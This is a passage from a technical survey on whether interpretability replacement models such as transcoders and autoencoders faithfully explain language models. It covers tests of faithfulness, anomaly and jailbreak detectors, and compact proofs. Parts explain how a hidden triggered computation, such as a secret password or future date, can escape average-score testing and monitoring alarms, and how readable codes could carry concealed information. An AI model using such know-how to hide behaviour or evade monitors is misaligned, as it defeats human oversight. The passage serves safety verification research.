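*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes changing the model instead of replacing its attention layers. The researchers trained GPT-2 further so that it had far fewer attention connections. They trained cross-layer transcoders for both the sparse and the ordinary version and report replacement scores above 0.80. Over ten pruned graphs, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer connections between pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer attention heads than the ordinary model to account for 90% of the attention layers'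 contribution.

That leaves a researcher with far fewer attention connections to examine. The result shows how many connections matter, but it doesn't explain why the model formed them. The score of 0.80 also isn't directly comparable with the 0.617 for Qwen, since GPT-2 has a third as many layers and the prompts were different.

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights, not its activations, into simpler parts. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues described early successes with it in small networks. This method has no transcoder whose errors could become error nodes, so a replacement score would need a new definition to apply to it.

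The weight-sparse transformers mentioned earlier don't need a trained imitation, because researchers can look for circuits among the model's own few connections. Those circuits include attention, but their scores come from mean ablation on particular tasks, whereas Anthropic's 50% comes from replacing every MLP on varied text. The explanation also applies only to the specially trained model, so a high score would not show how much of an existing model such as Haiku anyone could explain.

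## Does a matching replacement show that the mechanism is understood?

Even if a replacement model gave the same output as the original on every test prompt, researchers could still be wrong about the original in two ways. The replacement might reach its outputs by different steps, or the researchers might have misdescribed the features it uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call matching outputs "behavioural faithfulness" and matching internal steps "explanatory faithfulness". Anthropic's researchers call the latter "mechanistic faithfulness".

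### A transcoder with the wrong mechanism

Because a transcoder imitates a layer's computation, it can get the right output from steps that the model never takes.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) describes a layer that takes a list of numbers between −1 and 1 and returns their absolute values. The layer uses two units for each number, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A transcoder trained on random lists learns almost exactly these units. Olah then repeated one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up about 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed an extra feature, absent from the original layer, that is active on p and outputs the whole answer for p.

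The extra feature appears because training penalises active features, and it handles p alone, whereas the ordinary units need three active features. Olah found that the effect depends on how often p occurs multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

A single feature could match the original layer on p by adding ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to each of the first three outputs, which gives 1, 1, 1. If x₁ falls to 0.7, the original layer returns 0.7, 1, 1, but this feature alone gives 0.7, 0.7, 0.7. Other features could make up the difference, but the transcoder's perfect output on p doesn't show whether they do.

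The mismatch is visible in the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At p, each of the original layer's first three outputs depends only on the corresponding input, but with the special feature each depends on all three. Six of the nine entries are therefore wrong, even though the output is exactly right. When Olah penalised differences between the two Jacobians during training, the special feature disappeared, although some other features were slightly distorted.

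This remedy may not work for language models. A transcoder can satisfy the new penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active. Matching a real layer's Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable, because superposition probably adds many small effects to it that an explanation should leave out. Olah calls the note very preliminary. It shows that a transcoder can learn a mechanism the original lacks, but not how often this happens.

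A transcoder for a single layer has limited room to diverge, because it has to reproduce the model's state after every step. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after each operation, which would probably make them the same program. Cross-layer transcoders relax the requirement, because a feature at one layer also writes to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows in a toy model that cross-layer transcoders can turn a computation with several steps into a sum of one-step computations.

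For example, a network might check in one layer whether *a* differs from *b* and whether *c* differs from *d*, then check in the next layer whether both are true. Only 4 of the 16 possible inputs pass. A cross-layer transcoder could give each of those four inputs its own first-layer feature and write the final answer directly to the second layer. With a few more features for the intermediate results, it could match both layers on all 16 inputs without showing that the second layer combines the two checks.

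The training penalty in *Circuit Tracing* is lower for such shortcuts than for adding a second feature. It depends on the combined length of all of a feature's output directions. If a feature writes equally strongly to two layers instead of one, that length grows by a factor of √2, so the penalty rises by at most 41%. Adding a second feature of the same strength would double the penalty.

If a replacement agreed with the original on every possible input, it would always predict the original's outputs correctly, even with a different mechanism. But researchers can test only some inputs, and they rely on the mechanism to predict the rest. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a cross-layer transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function and make serious errors on unfamiliar inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition doesn't remove this problem, because it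 compares activations layer by layer but only over a chosen distribution of inputs. A transcoder like Olah's could therefore satisfy it.

### Disturbing both models

Nobody knows a language model's mechanism in enough detail to compare it directly with a replacement's. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed the original model's activations and checked whether it responded as their attribution graphs predicted. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the graph and recorded how the features downstream of it changed. The Spearman correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. This statistic compares two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, so the graphs were fairly good at separating strong influences from weak ones. It doesn't test whether the graphs predicted the size of an effect, and it doesn't test direction either,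 because the researchers used absolute values.

Some agreement was almost inevitable because, when researchers hold attention fixed, the transcoder's own weights almost fully determine the direct effect of one feature on another. The informative cases are indirect effects, in which feature A excites feature B and B then excites feature C.

A broader test used the local replacement model, which matches the original exactly until someone disturbs it. Ameisen and colleagues added a vector at one token in both models and compared the resulting changes in later layers. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the error is a share of the squared size of the original's change, a cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the error at that layer comes from the direction of the change and little from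 its size.

The local replacement and the original model diverge further with every layer. The match in direction worsens gradually, but the match in size can become very poor. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the local replacement keeps the factors that rescale the residual stream fixed, while the original adjusts them. They also fixed the attention patterns in both models, so the test leaves out any divergence that would arise through attention.

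Larger transcoders match the original network's outputs more often, but they did slightly worse on direction and much worse on size. Choosing a transcoder by its output score could therefore favour one that is less faithful to the mechanism.

Some case studies are more encouraging. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph included a Texas feature that led to the answer "Austin". When they replaced that feature with a California feature, the original model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat this kind of intervention as the best available standard, because a replacement with the wrong mechanism would tend to predict effects that the original doesn't show. They add that the features still belong to the transcoder, so the check is only partly independent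 of it.

Such experiments are also coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once and reported the layer where the effect was largest. To change an answer, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their original strength instead of just switching them off.

### Scores from random networks

A score can be high for reasons unrelated to what a network has learned. To check for this, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. For each autoencoder, they had a language model describe 100 features, then scored each description by how well a language model could use it to recognise the tokens on which the feature was active.

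In many settings, the description scores and the accuracy of the autoencoders' reconstructions were about the same for random networks as for trained ones. The differences were larger in the smallest models. In a control that gave the trained model random vectors in place of tokens, the description scores fell to near chance. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which random layers may preserve. If so, the descriptions could be accurate without explaining any of the computation that training added.

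Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers of trained models respond to a wider range of tokens, which may mean that they are more abstract. In random networks, features in later layers still respond to only one or a few tokens. Loss recovered is not useful for this comparison, because a random network's loss is very poor with or without an autoencoder.

*SAEBench* reports a similar experiment with more favourable results. Autoencoders for a trained Pythia model did much better than those for a random one on most tests involving known concepts, but only slightly better on automated descriptions. The random model's autoencoders did better on one test, and *SAEBench* warns that differences in baseline accuracy can make these comparisons misleading. The results are still evidence that autoencoders capture something the model learned, even if the usual description scores barely reflect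 it.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. They tried fixing the decoder at random values, fixing the encoder at random values, and keeping each decoder direction close to a random starting point. They report these scores:

| Measure | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
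|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Identifying known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In the version with a random starting point, each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its start, but it can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to that start. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a cosine of about 0.02. An autoencoder under this constraint could therefore learn a good deal about real features, so a high score for it is weaker evidence against the measures than a high score for a completely fixed decoder would be.

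In a more realistic version of the artificial-data experiment described earlier, Korznikov and colleagues made some features much more common than others. Three of four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but found only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth type found 43% of the true features.

### Running a network on written descriptions

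Even if a replacement has the right mechanism, people mostly know its features through short labels. Ameisen and colleagues had an unusual chance to check some labels, because they could record each feature's activity on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on ordinary text. For example, they had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect worse mistakes with features that are harder to define, such as the dozens related to refusing requests.

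The strictest test of a feature's label is to run the network using activity predicted from that label, as Paulo and Belrose did with Pythia 160M. They had the language model Llama 3 8B rate from 0 to 10 how active each feature should be on the last token of a text, then averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Llama gave each one. They adjusted the result to the feature's usual distribution of activity and kept only the strongest predictions. Testing 10,000 pieces of text took about 327 million predictions.

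Measuring the damage in two stages helps to separate the transcoder's errors from errors in the descriptions. Replacing the layer with the ordinary transcoder raised Pythia's loss to that of an earlier version with about 25% of the training. Predicting the features' activity from their descriptions raised the loss further, to that of a version with 10% to 15% of the training. Zeroing the layer raised it by about the same amount. Results were similar for a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream.

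The result depends partly on how well the researchers can correct the predictions. Without the correction, the network performed too poorly when predictions replaced even 20% of the features' real values. With a more accurate estimate of how active each feature normally is, the rewritten network did better than one with the layer's output set to zero, so the descriptions contain some usable information. Paulo and Belrose expected a larger sample to help but could not afford to test this.

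Standard tests of feature descriptions are much easier to do well on. In one common test, a language model uses a description to distinguish 100 texts on which a feature is active from 100 on which it isn't. A description that led to false positives on 20% of the inactive texts could still get a respectable score. In the running transcoder, the same rate produces the more than 6,000 false positives per token mentioned earlier.

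Success in this experiment would have shown that the descriptions are specific enough to operate the transcoder, but not that the transcoder shares the original layer's mechanism. Llama also has about 50 times as many parameters as the Pythia model, and nobody has fully explained how Llama works. In principle, Llama's own knowledge could make up for a vague description.

### Passing activations through text

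In more recent work, a language model writes a new description for each activation instead of one per feature. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two modified copies of the language model being studied. One copy receives an activation in place of a word and writes several short paragraphs about it. The other reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation.

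Before the main training, the researchers teach the first copy to summarize the text that led to each activation, and the second to rebuild activations from those summaries. At this stage, the rebuilt activations typically explain 30% to 40% of the variance. The researchers then reward the first copy for descriptions that help the second, which raises the figure to 60% to 80% in the Claude models they tested. These figures can't be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's result, because variance explained doesn't measure how well the model would perform if it ran on the rebuilt activation. The method also rewrites an activation that the model has already computed, so its score doesn't test mechanistic faithfulness.

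The reconstruction score also doesn't test whether the text is true. Suppose the first copy wrote "rabbit" whenever the activation represented a mouse and "mouse" whenever it represented a rabbit. If the second copy learned the same code, it could rebuild those activations perfectly from wrong descriptions. The initial summaries and a penalty for straying from their style make such a code less likely, but the score wouldn't reveal it. Šekrst and Geld make the general point that a sentence can identify an activation without correctly describing what the activation does.

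Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false details in the descriptions. If a text mentions a dynasty, the description may name a king who doesn't appear in the text. Themes are more reliable than details, as are claims that recur at neighbouring tokens. Because the descriptions can be wrong, the researchers check their conclusions with other methods. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

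The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change the model's behaviour. Given the first line of a couplet, the model planned to end the second with "rabbit". They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the original model's residual stream. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This is evidence that the description's content is related to something the model uses. Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show a causal connection, but not that they establish what the internal state represents. A state that the text describes as a belief might instead be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a particular output.

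There is independent evidence that the descriptions contain true information. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests them on Qwen3-8B with facts that help predict text but that the model tends not to report, such as an essay writer's native language. Qwen almost always identified these facts more accurately from descriptions of four to eight of its activations than from the essay. But the test uses facts with known answers, so it can't confirm a description of the model's reasoning.

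A readable code can also carry information that a reader would never notice. *Pixel Auto-Encoder* (2026) describes a system that converts a language model's activation into a small picture mid-computation. Training steers the pictures towards recognisable objects, such as a ram. Each picture has 1,024 values with 32 possible levels each, enough for 5,120 bits, whereas picking out one object from a million takes only 20. The rest of the model could therefore depend on slight variations in shading that mean nothing to a viewer. The paper investigates whether its pictures carry information beyond their intended meaning. The same concern applies to text, because word choice and order can carry information beyond the plain meaning.

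### Does anyone have to understand the explanation?

Running a replacement doesn't require anyone to understand it. Ameisen and colleagues want features that people can interpret, but say it may one day be enough for an AI to interpret them.

Whether a matching replacement is enough for safety depends on the claim being made. A computer can check whether two models give the same outputs or respond similarly to a disturbance. Showing that a model contains nothing dangerous also requires someone to judge what its parts do, which takes some understanding of them. An accurate replacement with unreadable features could contain a dangerous mechanism that no one recognises.

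Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if people can understand the algorithms that let networks generalise to new data. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and present it as a conjecture. Even if it is true, it may not cover everything a safety inspector cares about, since networks can also memorise particular answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb.

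At one minute per feature, one person would need about 250 years of full-time work to read the 30 million features in the Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder, so some of the reading will have to be automated. The safety claim then also depends on how reliable the automated reader is. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, inadequate descriptions damaged the network's performance, which suggests one way to measure that reliability without a person reading every description. A person would still need to understand what the test measures and what counts as dangerous.

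The test must also be able to show that the reader is wrong. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who believes these texts reveal a model's true thoughts will treat the absence of an alarming description as evidence of safety. The Claude descriptions left 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, and each system examined only one layer, so the text could omit a dangerous computation even if every sentence in it were true.

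## Can a good average score hide a computation on rare inputs?

Most scores for replacement models are averages over many inputs, so rare inputs hardly affect them. A hidden computation may change the model's behaviour only when the input meets a particular condition, called its trigger, which may be very rare. An average score limits how badly a replacement can do on triggered inputs, but the limit is extremely loose when the trigger is rare.

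### What an average rules out

Suppose a trigger occurs with probability *p*, and let *e* be the average KL divergence between the original's predictions and the replacement's. Then

*e* = *p* × (average divergence on triggered inputs) + (1 − *p*) × (average divergence on other inputs)

KL divergence is never negative, so the first term can't be larger than *e*. Dividing by *p* gives

average divergence on triggered inputs ≤ *e* ÷ *p*

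The divergence reaches this limit when the replacement matches the original exactly on all other inputs, so the average alone can't give a tighter limit.

If the average divergence is 0.01 nats and a trigger occurs once in a million inputs, the limit on the average divergence over triggered inputs is 0.01 ÷ 0.000001 = 10,000 nats. This limit is too high to rule anything out, because 20 nats is already a complete change of behaviour. If the original model gives the next token a probability of 1, a divergence of 20 nats means that the replacement gives it a probability of about one in 500 million. A divergence of 20 nats on every triggered input would raise the overall average only from 0.01 to 0.01002 nats.

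Suppose researchers want to keep the average divergence on triggered inputs below 0.1 nats, a level at which the replacement would still give about 90% probability to a token that the original was certain of. If the trigger appears in one in a million inputs, *e* would have to be at most 0.0000001. The GPT-2 replacement that Lindsey and colleagues trained specifically to match the original's outputs had an average divergence of 0.20, which is two million times that limit if the figure is in nats.

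The gap between the two models' average losses doesn't limit how much their losses can differ on rare inputs, because errors can cancel out. The replacement's loss could be 20 nats higher than the original's on every input that triggers the rare computation and 0.00002 nats lower on every other input, and the averages would be practically equal.

An explanation that leaves out a hidden computation can even score higher than the network itself when both are judged against the correct answers. In the toy network, the added part reverses the answer when all three numbers are 7. The network therefore gets that input wrong, while the OR explanation, which omits that part, gets it right.

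### What a finite test set rules out

The limit of *e* ÷ *p* assumes that researchers know the true average over all inputs. In practice they estimate it from a sample, which will probably not contain a rare trigger. If the trigger occurs once in a million inputs, a random test set of 10,000 has a 99% chance of missing it. The measured average then leaves out the triggered behaviour, however extreme it is.

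Researchers learn more from checking the divergence on each input than from averaging it. If a fraction *p* of inputs contain the trigger, the chance that *n* independent inputs include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. This gives a rule of thumb called the rule of three. If none of the *n* inputs shows a large divergence, researchers can be 95% confident that large divergences occur on fewer than 3 ÷ *n* of all such inputs. For 10,000 inputs, that is about one in 3,300. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take 3 million inputs with no large divergence, and a model that received 100 million prompts a day could still receive the trigger 100 times a day.

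Counting tokens can make a test seem larger than it is. The earlier test of 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens covers 128,000 tokens. But if the trigger is a property of the whole text, such as its topic, each sequence counts as only one sample, so the sample size is 1,000 and the limit is 0.3%.

These limits apply only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test set. If no input is more than *r* times as common in deployment as in testing, the average divergence in deployment is at most *r* × *e*. If an input occurs in deployment but never in testing, no finite *r* exists, so the test score sets no limit. A trigger could easily be such an input, like a date that has not yet arrived or a password that only one person knows. That person can enter the password at any time, so its rarity in ordinary text is no protection.

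### Published explanations on unusual inputs

An explanation with a good average score can still do poorly on some inputs, but a real explanation doesn't necessarily do so. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested real circuits by looking for the inputs on which three published ones differ most from the full model. One circuit is for the Mary-and-John task, another completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year, and the third fills in the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation.

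For each task, they drew a million pairs of inputs. The circuit processed one input, and the other supplied the values for resampling ablation. The two inputs matched in most details, as they had in earlier tests of these circuits. In the Mary-and-John task, for example, the sentences had different names but the same place and object. The KL divergences from the full model, in nats, were as follows:

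| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | 99.99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.59 | 2.49 | 5.34 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 4.57 | 7.33 | 9.97 |
| Year comparison | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

For the Mary-and-John circuit, the worst 0.01% of pairs each had a divergence of at least 5.3 nats, but together they contribute less than 0.001 nats to the mean of 0.59.

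The sentences that caused these failures look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The model's top answer is "Stephen", and the circuit's is "Jacob". The circuit did especially badly on sentences about a kiss or a necklace. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts and become active when the object is romantic. If so, the average score hid a computation, though a harmless one. But they did not trace the parts responsible, and sentences about a basketball were also among the worst.

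Some of the divergence probably comes from the substituted activations rather than from anything missing in the circuit. In a harsher test, the researchers combined inputs without matching their details, and the mean divergence for the Mary-and-John circuit rose from 0.59 to 5.15. In seven of the ten worst cases for the Python task, the substituted activations came from a single function with a parameter called "file". The circuit often output "file" even when the function it was supposed to complete had no such parameter.

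The year-comparison circuit did much better. Even in the ten worst cases of the harsher test, its most likely answer matched the model's, so a good average doesn't always hide bad results on rare inputs. But all the inputs followed fixed templates, and the Mary-and-John sentences used only eight objects. The tests therefore didn't cover more unusual cases, such as one that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso raise, in which Mary is secretly planning to give someone an atomic bomb.

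Replacement models are run on a wider range of text, and they also seem to do worse on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues studied a malware request that asks for an Office macro that searches for passwords, with the letters of several words scrambled. The model refused. Features related to refusal were active by the time it began its reply, but error nodes on the scrambled words kept the researchers from tracing what had activated those features. They think the many error nodes may be unsurprising, since the prompt is unlike typical text and so the transcoder is likely to predict the model's activity badly.

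In this case, a safety-relevant decision clearly depended on computation that the replacement had missed, though a single prompt doesn't show how quickly fidelity falls as text becomes less typical.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a more systematic test with sparse autoencoders. The researchers gave each text an "energy" score that combines the autoencoder's reconstruction error with the number of spurious features that become active. They compared the training data with text with added typos, and the score rose as typos increased from 20% to 80%. The pattern held when they retrained the autoencoder from different random starting weights.

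### Better test data and the tail

One response is to measure fidelity on inputs where triggers are more common, such as red-team prompts, which are written to provoke harmful behaviour. If 1% of a red-team set contains a certain trigger, an average divergence of 0.01 nats on that set limits the average divergence on the triggered prompts to 1 nat instead of 10,000. The red-team average has to be reported separately, however. If researchers mixed 1,000 of these prompts with a million ordinary ones and reported a single average of 0.01 nats, the limit would rise to about 1,000 nats.

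This works well for triggers that red-teamers think of or come across, but it doesn't help detect a secret password, which is about as unlikely to appear in a red-team set as in ordinary text.

Data from deployment helps with a different problem. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder on text unlike its training data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained an autoencoder on the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4o as it processed pre-training documents, then applied it to chat conversations with versions of the model that had received further training. A fidelity score from real chats would cover such conversations, unlike one from the documents, but it would not cover inputs that users have not yet sent.

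Another response is to report the tail of the distribution as well as the mean. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove how many independent samples this takes. To get an upper limit on a percentile, a researcher sorts the measured divergences from smallest to largest and picks one slightly further up the list than that percentile. In a sample of 1,049, the value 99.5% of the way up is above the true 99th percentile with 95% probability. Using the value 99.95% of the way up to bound the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence takes 31,236 samples.

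These sample sizes are manageable, and the extra figures are useful. A reader who sees a mean of 0.59 next to a maximum of 8.83 knows that something is wrong, and researchers can start by examining the worst inputs. But the sample may have missed a worse input, so its maximum is not an upper bound for all inputs. Establishing an upper bound requires a proof, and even estimating the chance of a very rare failure requires methods that don't rely on the failure appearing in a random sample.

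### Reconstruction error as an alarm

Researchers could also measure the reconstruction error on every input the model receives, rather than on a test set. If the error were unusually high, the system could alert a person or decline to answer. Nobody would need to know the trigger in advance or estimate how often it occurs. The scrambled malware request would probably have set off such an alarm, but the model handled that request properly, so the alarm would have detected an unfamiliar input rather than dangerous behaviour.

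Detection and false-alarm rates for exactly this kind of alarm are hard to find, but researchers have tested several related detectors. They usually report AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random abnormal input a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, used reconstruction error to detect jailbreaks in models that take images as well as text. Jailbreaks are inputs designed to get around a model's safety training. They trained a simple classifier at each layer to estimate how likely the model is to treat an input as unsafe. They then trained an autoencoder to reconstruct the list of estimates for safe inputs, and flagged any input whose list the autoencoder reconstructed badly. The AUROC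 was at least 0.9997 on all five types of attack in all three models.

The result is impressive, but the task was easier than detecting an arbitrary hidden computation. The researchers had trained the classifiers on labelled safe and unsafe prompts, so the autoencoder received only information already known to be relevant to safety. By contrast, a transcoder's reconstruction error combines everything it gets wrong, most of which has nothing to do with safety.

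Detectors without that advantage have had mixed results. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one set and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another. The detectors were given only easy questions with names from the first set as trusted examples, and then had to detect when a model was using the faulty rule on harder questions with new names. One detector counted the sparse-autoencoder features that were active on a new input but had never been active on the trusted examples.

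On Llama 3.1 8B, this detector had an average AUROC of 0.74, about the same as detectors that used the raw activations. It was nearly perfect on addition, at 0.998. On some other tasks the detectors did no better than chance because the model had not learned to behave differently for the two sets of names. The model had learned both modes for judging sentiment, yet the AUROC on that task still averaged 0.53 across detectors, and the best was 0.74. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked for every model and task.

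*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) compared the features active on each image with the average for the class the model assigned it to. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the detector for a vision transformer missed 26.4% of unusual ones, averaged over eight collections. It missed only 3.5% of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs the model was trained on, but 83.8% of the images in the hardest collection. Like the feature-counting detector, it used features rather than reconstruction error, so a detector based on the error might do better or worse.

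*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the jailbreak study, points out that AUROC is also an average, taken over all possible thresholds. A working alarm uses only one threshold. With false alarms allowed on just 1% of safe inputs, most of the competing methods had very low detection rates, and many detected no attacks.

If one input in a million contains the trigger, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real one, even if it never missed a trigger. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a detector that monitors all of a model's layers. It cut the success rate of three planted attacks to between 0% and 1%, but its false-alarm rate was between 15.5% and 20%, or at least 155,000 false alarms per million inputs.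 Such a detector might be acceptable if it only sent inputs to an automatic check that takes little compute, but not if each alarm required a person's attention or blocked the user's request.

The alarm also works only if the hidden computation makes the error noticeably larger than usual. The usual error is already substantial, and its normal variation could hide the effect of a small change in an activation. A trigger made of familiar parts, such as a common name together with an ordinary date, might not raise the error at all. Researchers can at least plant triggers to test whether this happens.

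## Can worst-case guarantees take the place of average scores?

Average scores and random tests reveal little about very rare inputs, but a proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input. The toy network has only 1,000 inputs, so this check would find the hidden part that reverses one answer. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens, which is too many to run. A proof about such a model would have to use knowledge of how it works to cover many prompts at once.

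### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to pick out the largest of four integers, each from 0 to 63, which gives 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Each transformer has one attention head, no MLP layer and about 8,300 parameters. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

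All of these models work in much the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it finds there to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so if the input contains 50, 49 and two much smaller numbers, the 50 gets about 77% of the attention and the 49 gets most of the rest.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a program that reads a model's weights and calculates a number. The second is a mathematical argument that, for any weights at all, this number can't be higher than the model's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the amount of arithmetic in the program. They also estimate how many free numbers someone would still need to describe the model's behaviour after accepting the proof's assumptions about its structure:

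| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Free numbers left | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.9% |
| Check only simplified inputs | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Consider two numbers at a time | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared terms | 2 million | 8,000 | 34.9% |

The second proof works because the head's output is a weighted average of contributions from the four positions. If the model is right on inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and copies of one other number, it must also be right when the other numbers are mixed. To certify (10, 20, 50, 30), for example, the program checks simpler inputs such as (10, 10, 50, 30) and (20, 20, 50, 30). This cuts the arithmetic by a factor of about 4 million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

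The shorter proofs consider two numbers at a time and assume the worst about everything else. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation because it gives each unexplained part the value that would do the most damage.

The correction in the third proof shows how much a little more understanding can improve a guarantee. Suppose one part of a calculation contributes *y* and another contributes −*y*, where *y* is either 0 or 10. The total is always 0. But a proof that takes the worst case for each part separately adds 0 from the first to −10 from the second, as though *y* could have two values at once. Grouping the two terms before taking the worst case avoids this. In the transformers, a similar correction doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

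*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess any mechanistic explanation, however it was produced. Compact proofs have a clear advantage over causal scrubbing, which can give a false hypothesis a high score. A proof's argument holds for any weights, so a false explanation can lower the guaranteed accuracy but can't raise it above the true accuracy.

Even so, the proof guarantees only average accuracy over inputs. A bound of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 inputs on which the model might be wrong, and a hidden computation that ruined one answer in a million would affect only 17. In this small task, a researcher could run the model on every uncertified input. But if a proof certified all but a billionth of a language model's 20-token prompts, about 10⁸⁵ prompts would remain, too many to check this way.

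### How small errors ruin a bound

The transformer's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices together. One simple pattern in the product is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest, so approximating the product by that pattern alone leaves only a small error. Gross and colleagues also tried approximating each matrix separately, to save the computation needed to multiply them. The four errors were small too, but the researchers had to assume in the proof that they combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

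A rough calculation shows why. Each entry in the product of two of these matrices is a sum of up to 32 terms. If each term is randomly +1 or −1, the sum is typically about √32, or 5.7, but it can reach 32. A worst-case limit is therefore about 5.7 times too large after one multiplication and about 180 times too large after three. In a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, each multiplication would loosen the limit by a factor of 64.

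Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up in a neural network. If so, a short proof has to allow for combinations of errors that never occur. This problem would be much worse with current replacement models, since even the best Qwen transcoder described earlier left 27% of the variance unexplained. A bound that allowed errors of that size to reinforce one another through 36 layers would almost certainly be too loose to rule anything out.

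Gross and colleagues repeated the work on 604 more models, trained on lists of various lengths, but left MLP layers and more complex tasks to future research. No one seems to have published a compact proof for a model even as large as GPT-2 small, which has about 15,000 times as many parameters as these models.

### Guarantees for circuits

Most formal verification of neural networks concerns small changes to one particular input. It might show, for instance, that no slight change in brightness can alter an image's label. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verification tools to find circuits with three kinds of guarantee:

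- **Inputs:** the circuit stays faithful throughout a continuous region of inputs, including points that nobody tested.
- **Substituted values:** the circuit stays faithful for every value in a continuous range that the ablated components might take.
- **Minimality:** the circuit contains no unnecessary parts, under several definitions of "unnecessary".

The second guarantee addresses a problem with many of the scores in earlier sections, which depended on the choice of ablation. It holds for every value in the range at once, but not for values outside it.

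The guarantee for inputs has a similar limit and suits images better than text. Pixel values vary continuously, so a region around one image contains many other realistic images. Text consists of separate tokens, and most points near a token's vector don't correspond to any token. A small region around an ordinary prompt would not include a prompt containing a secret password, because that is a different sequence of tokens.

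### Estimates that new evidence can overturn

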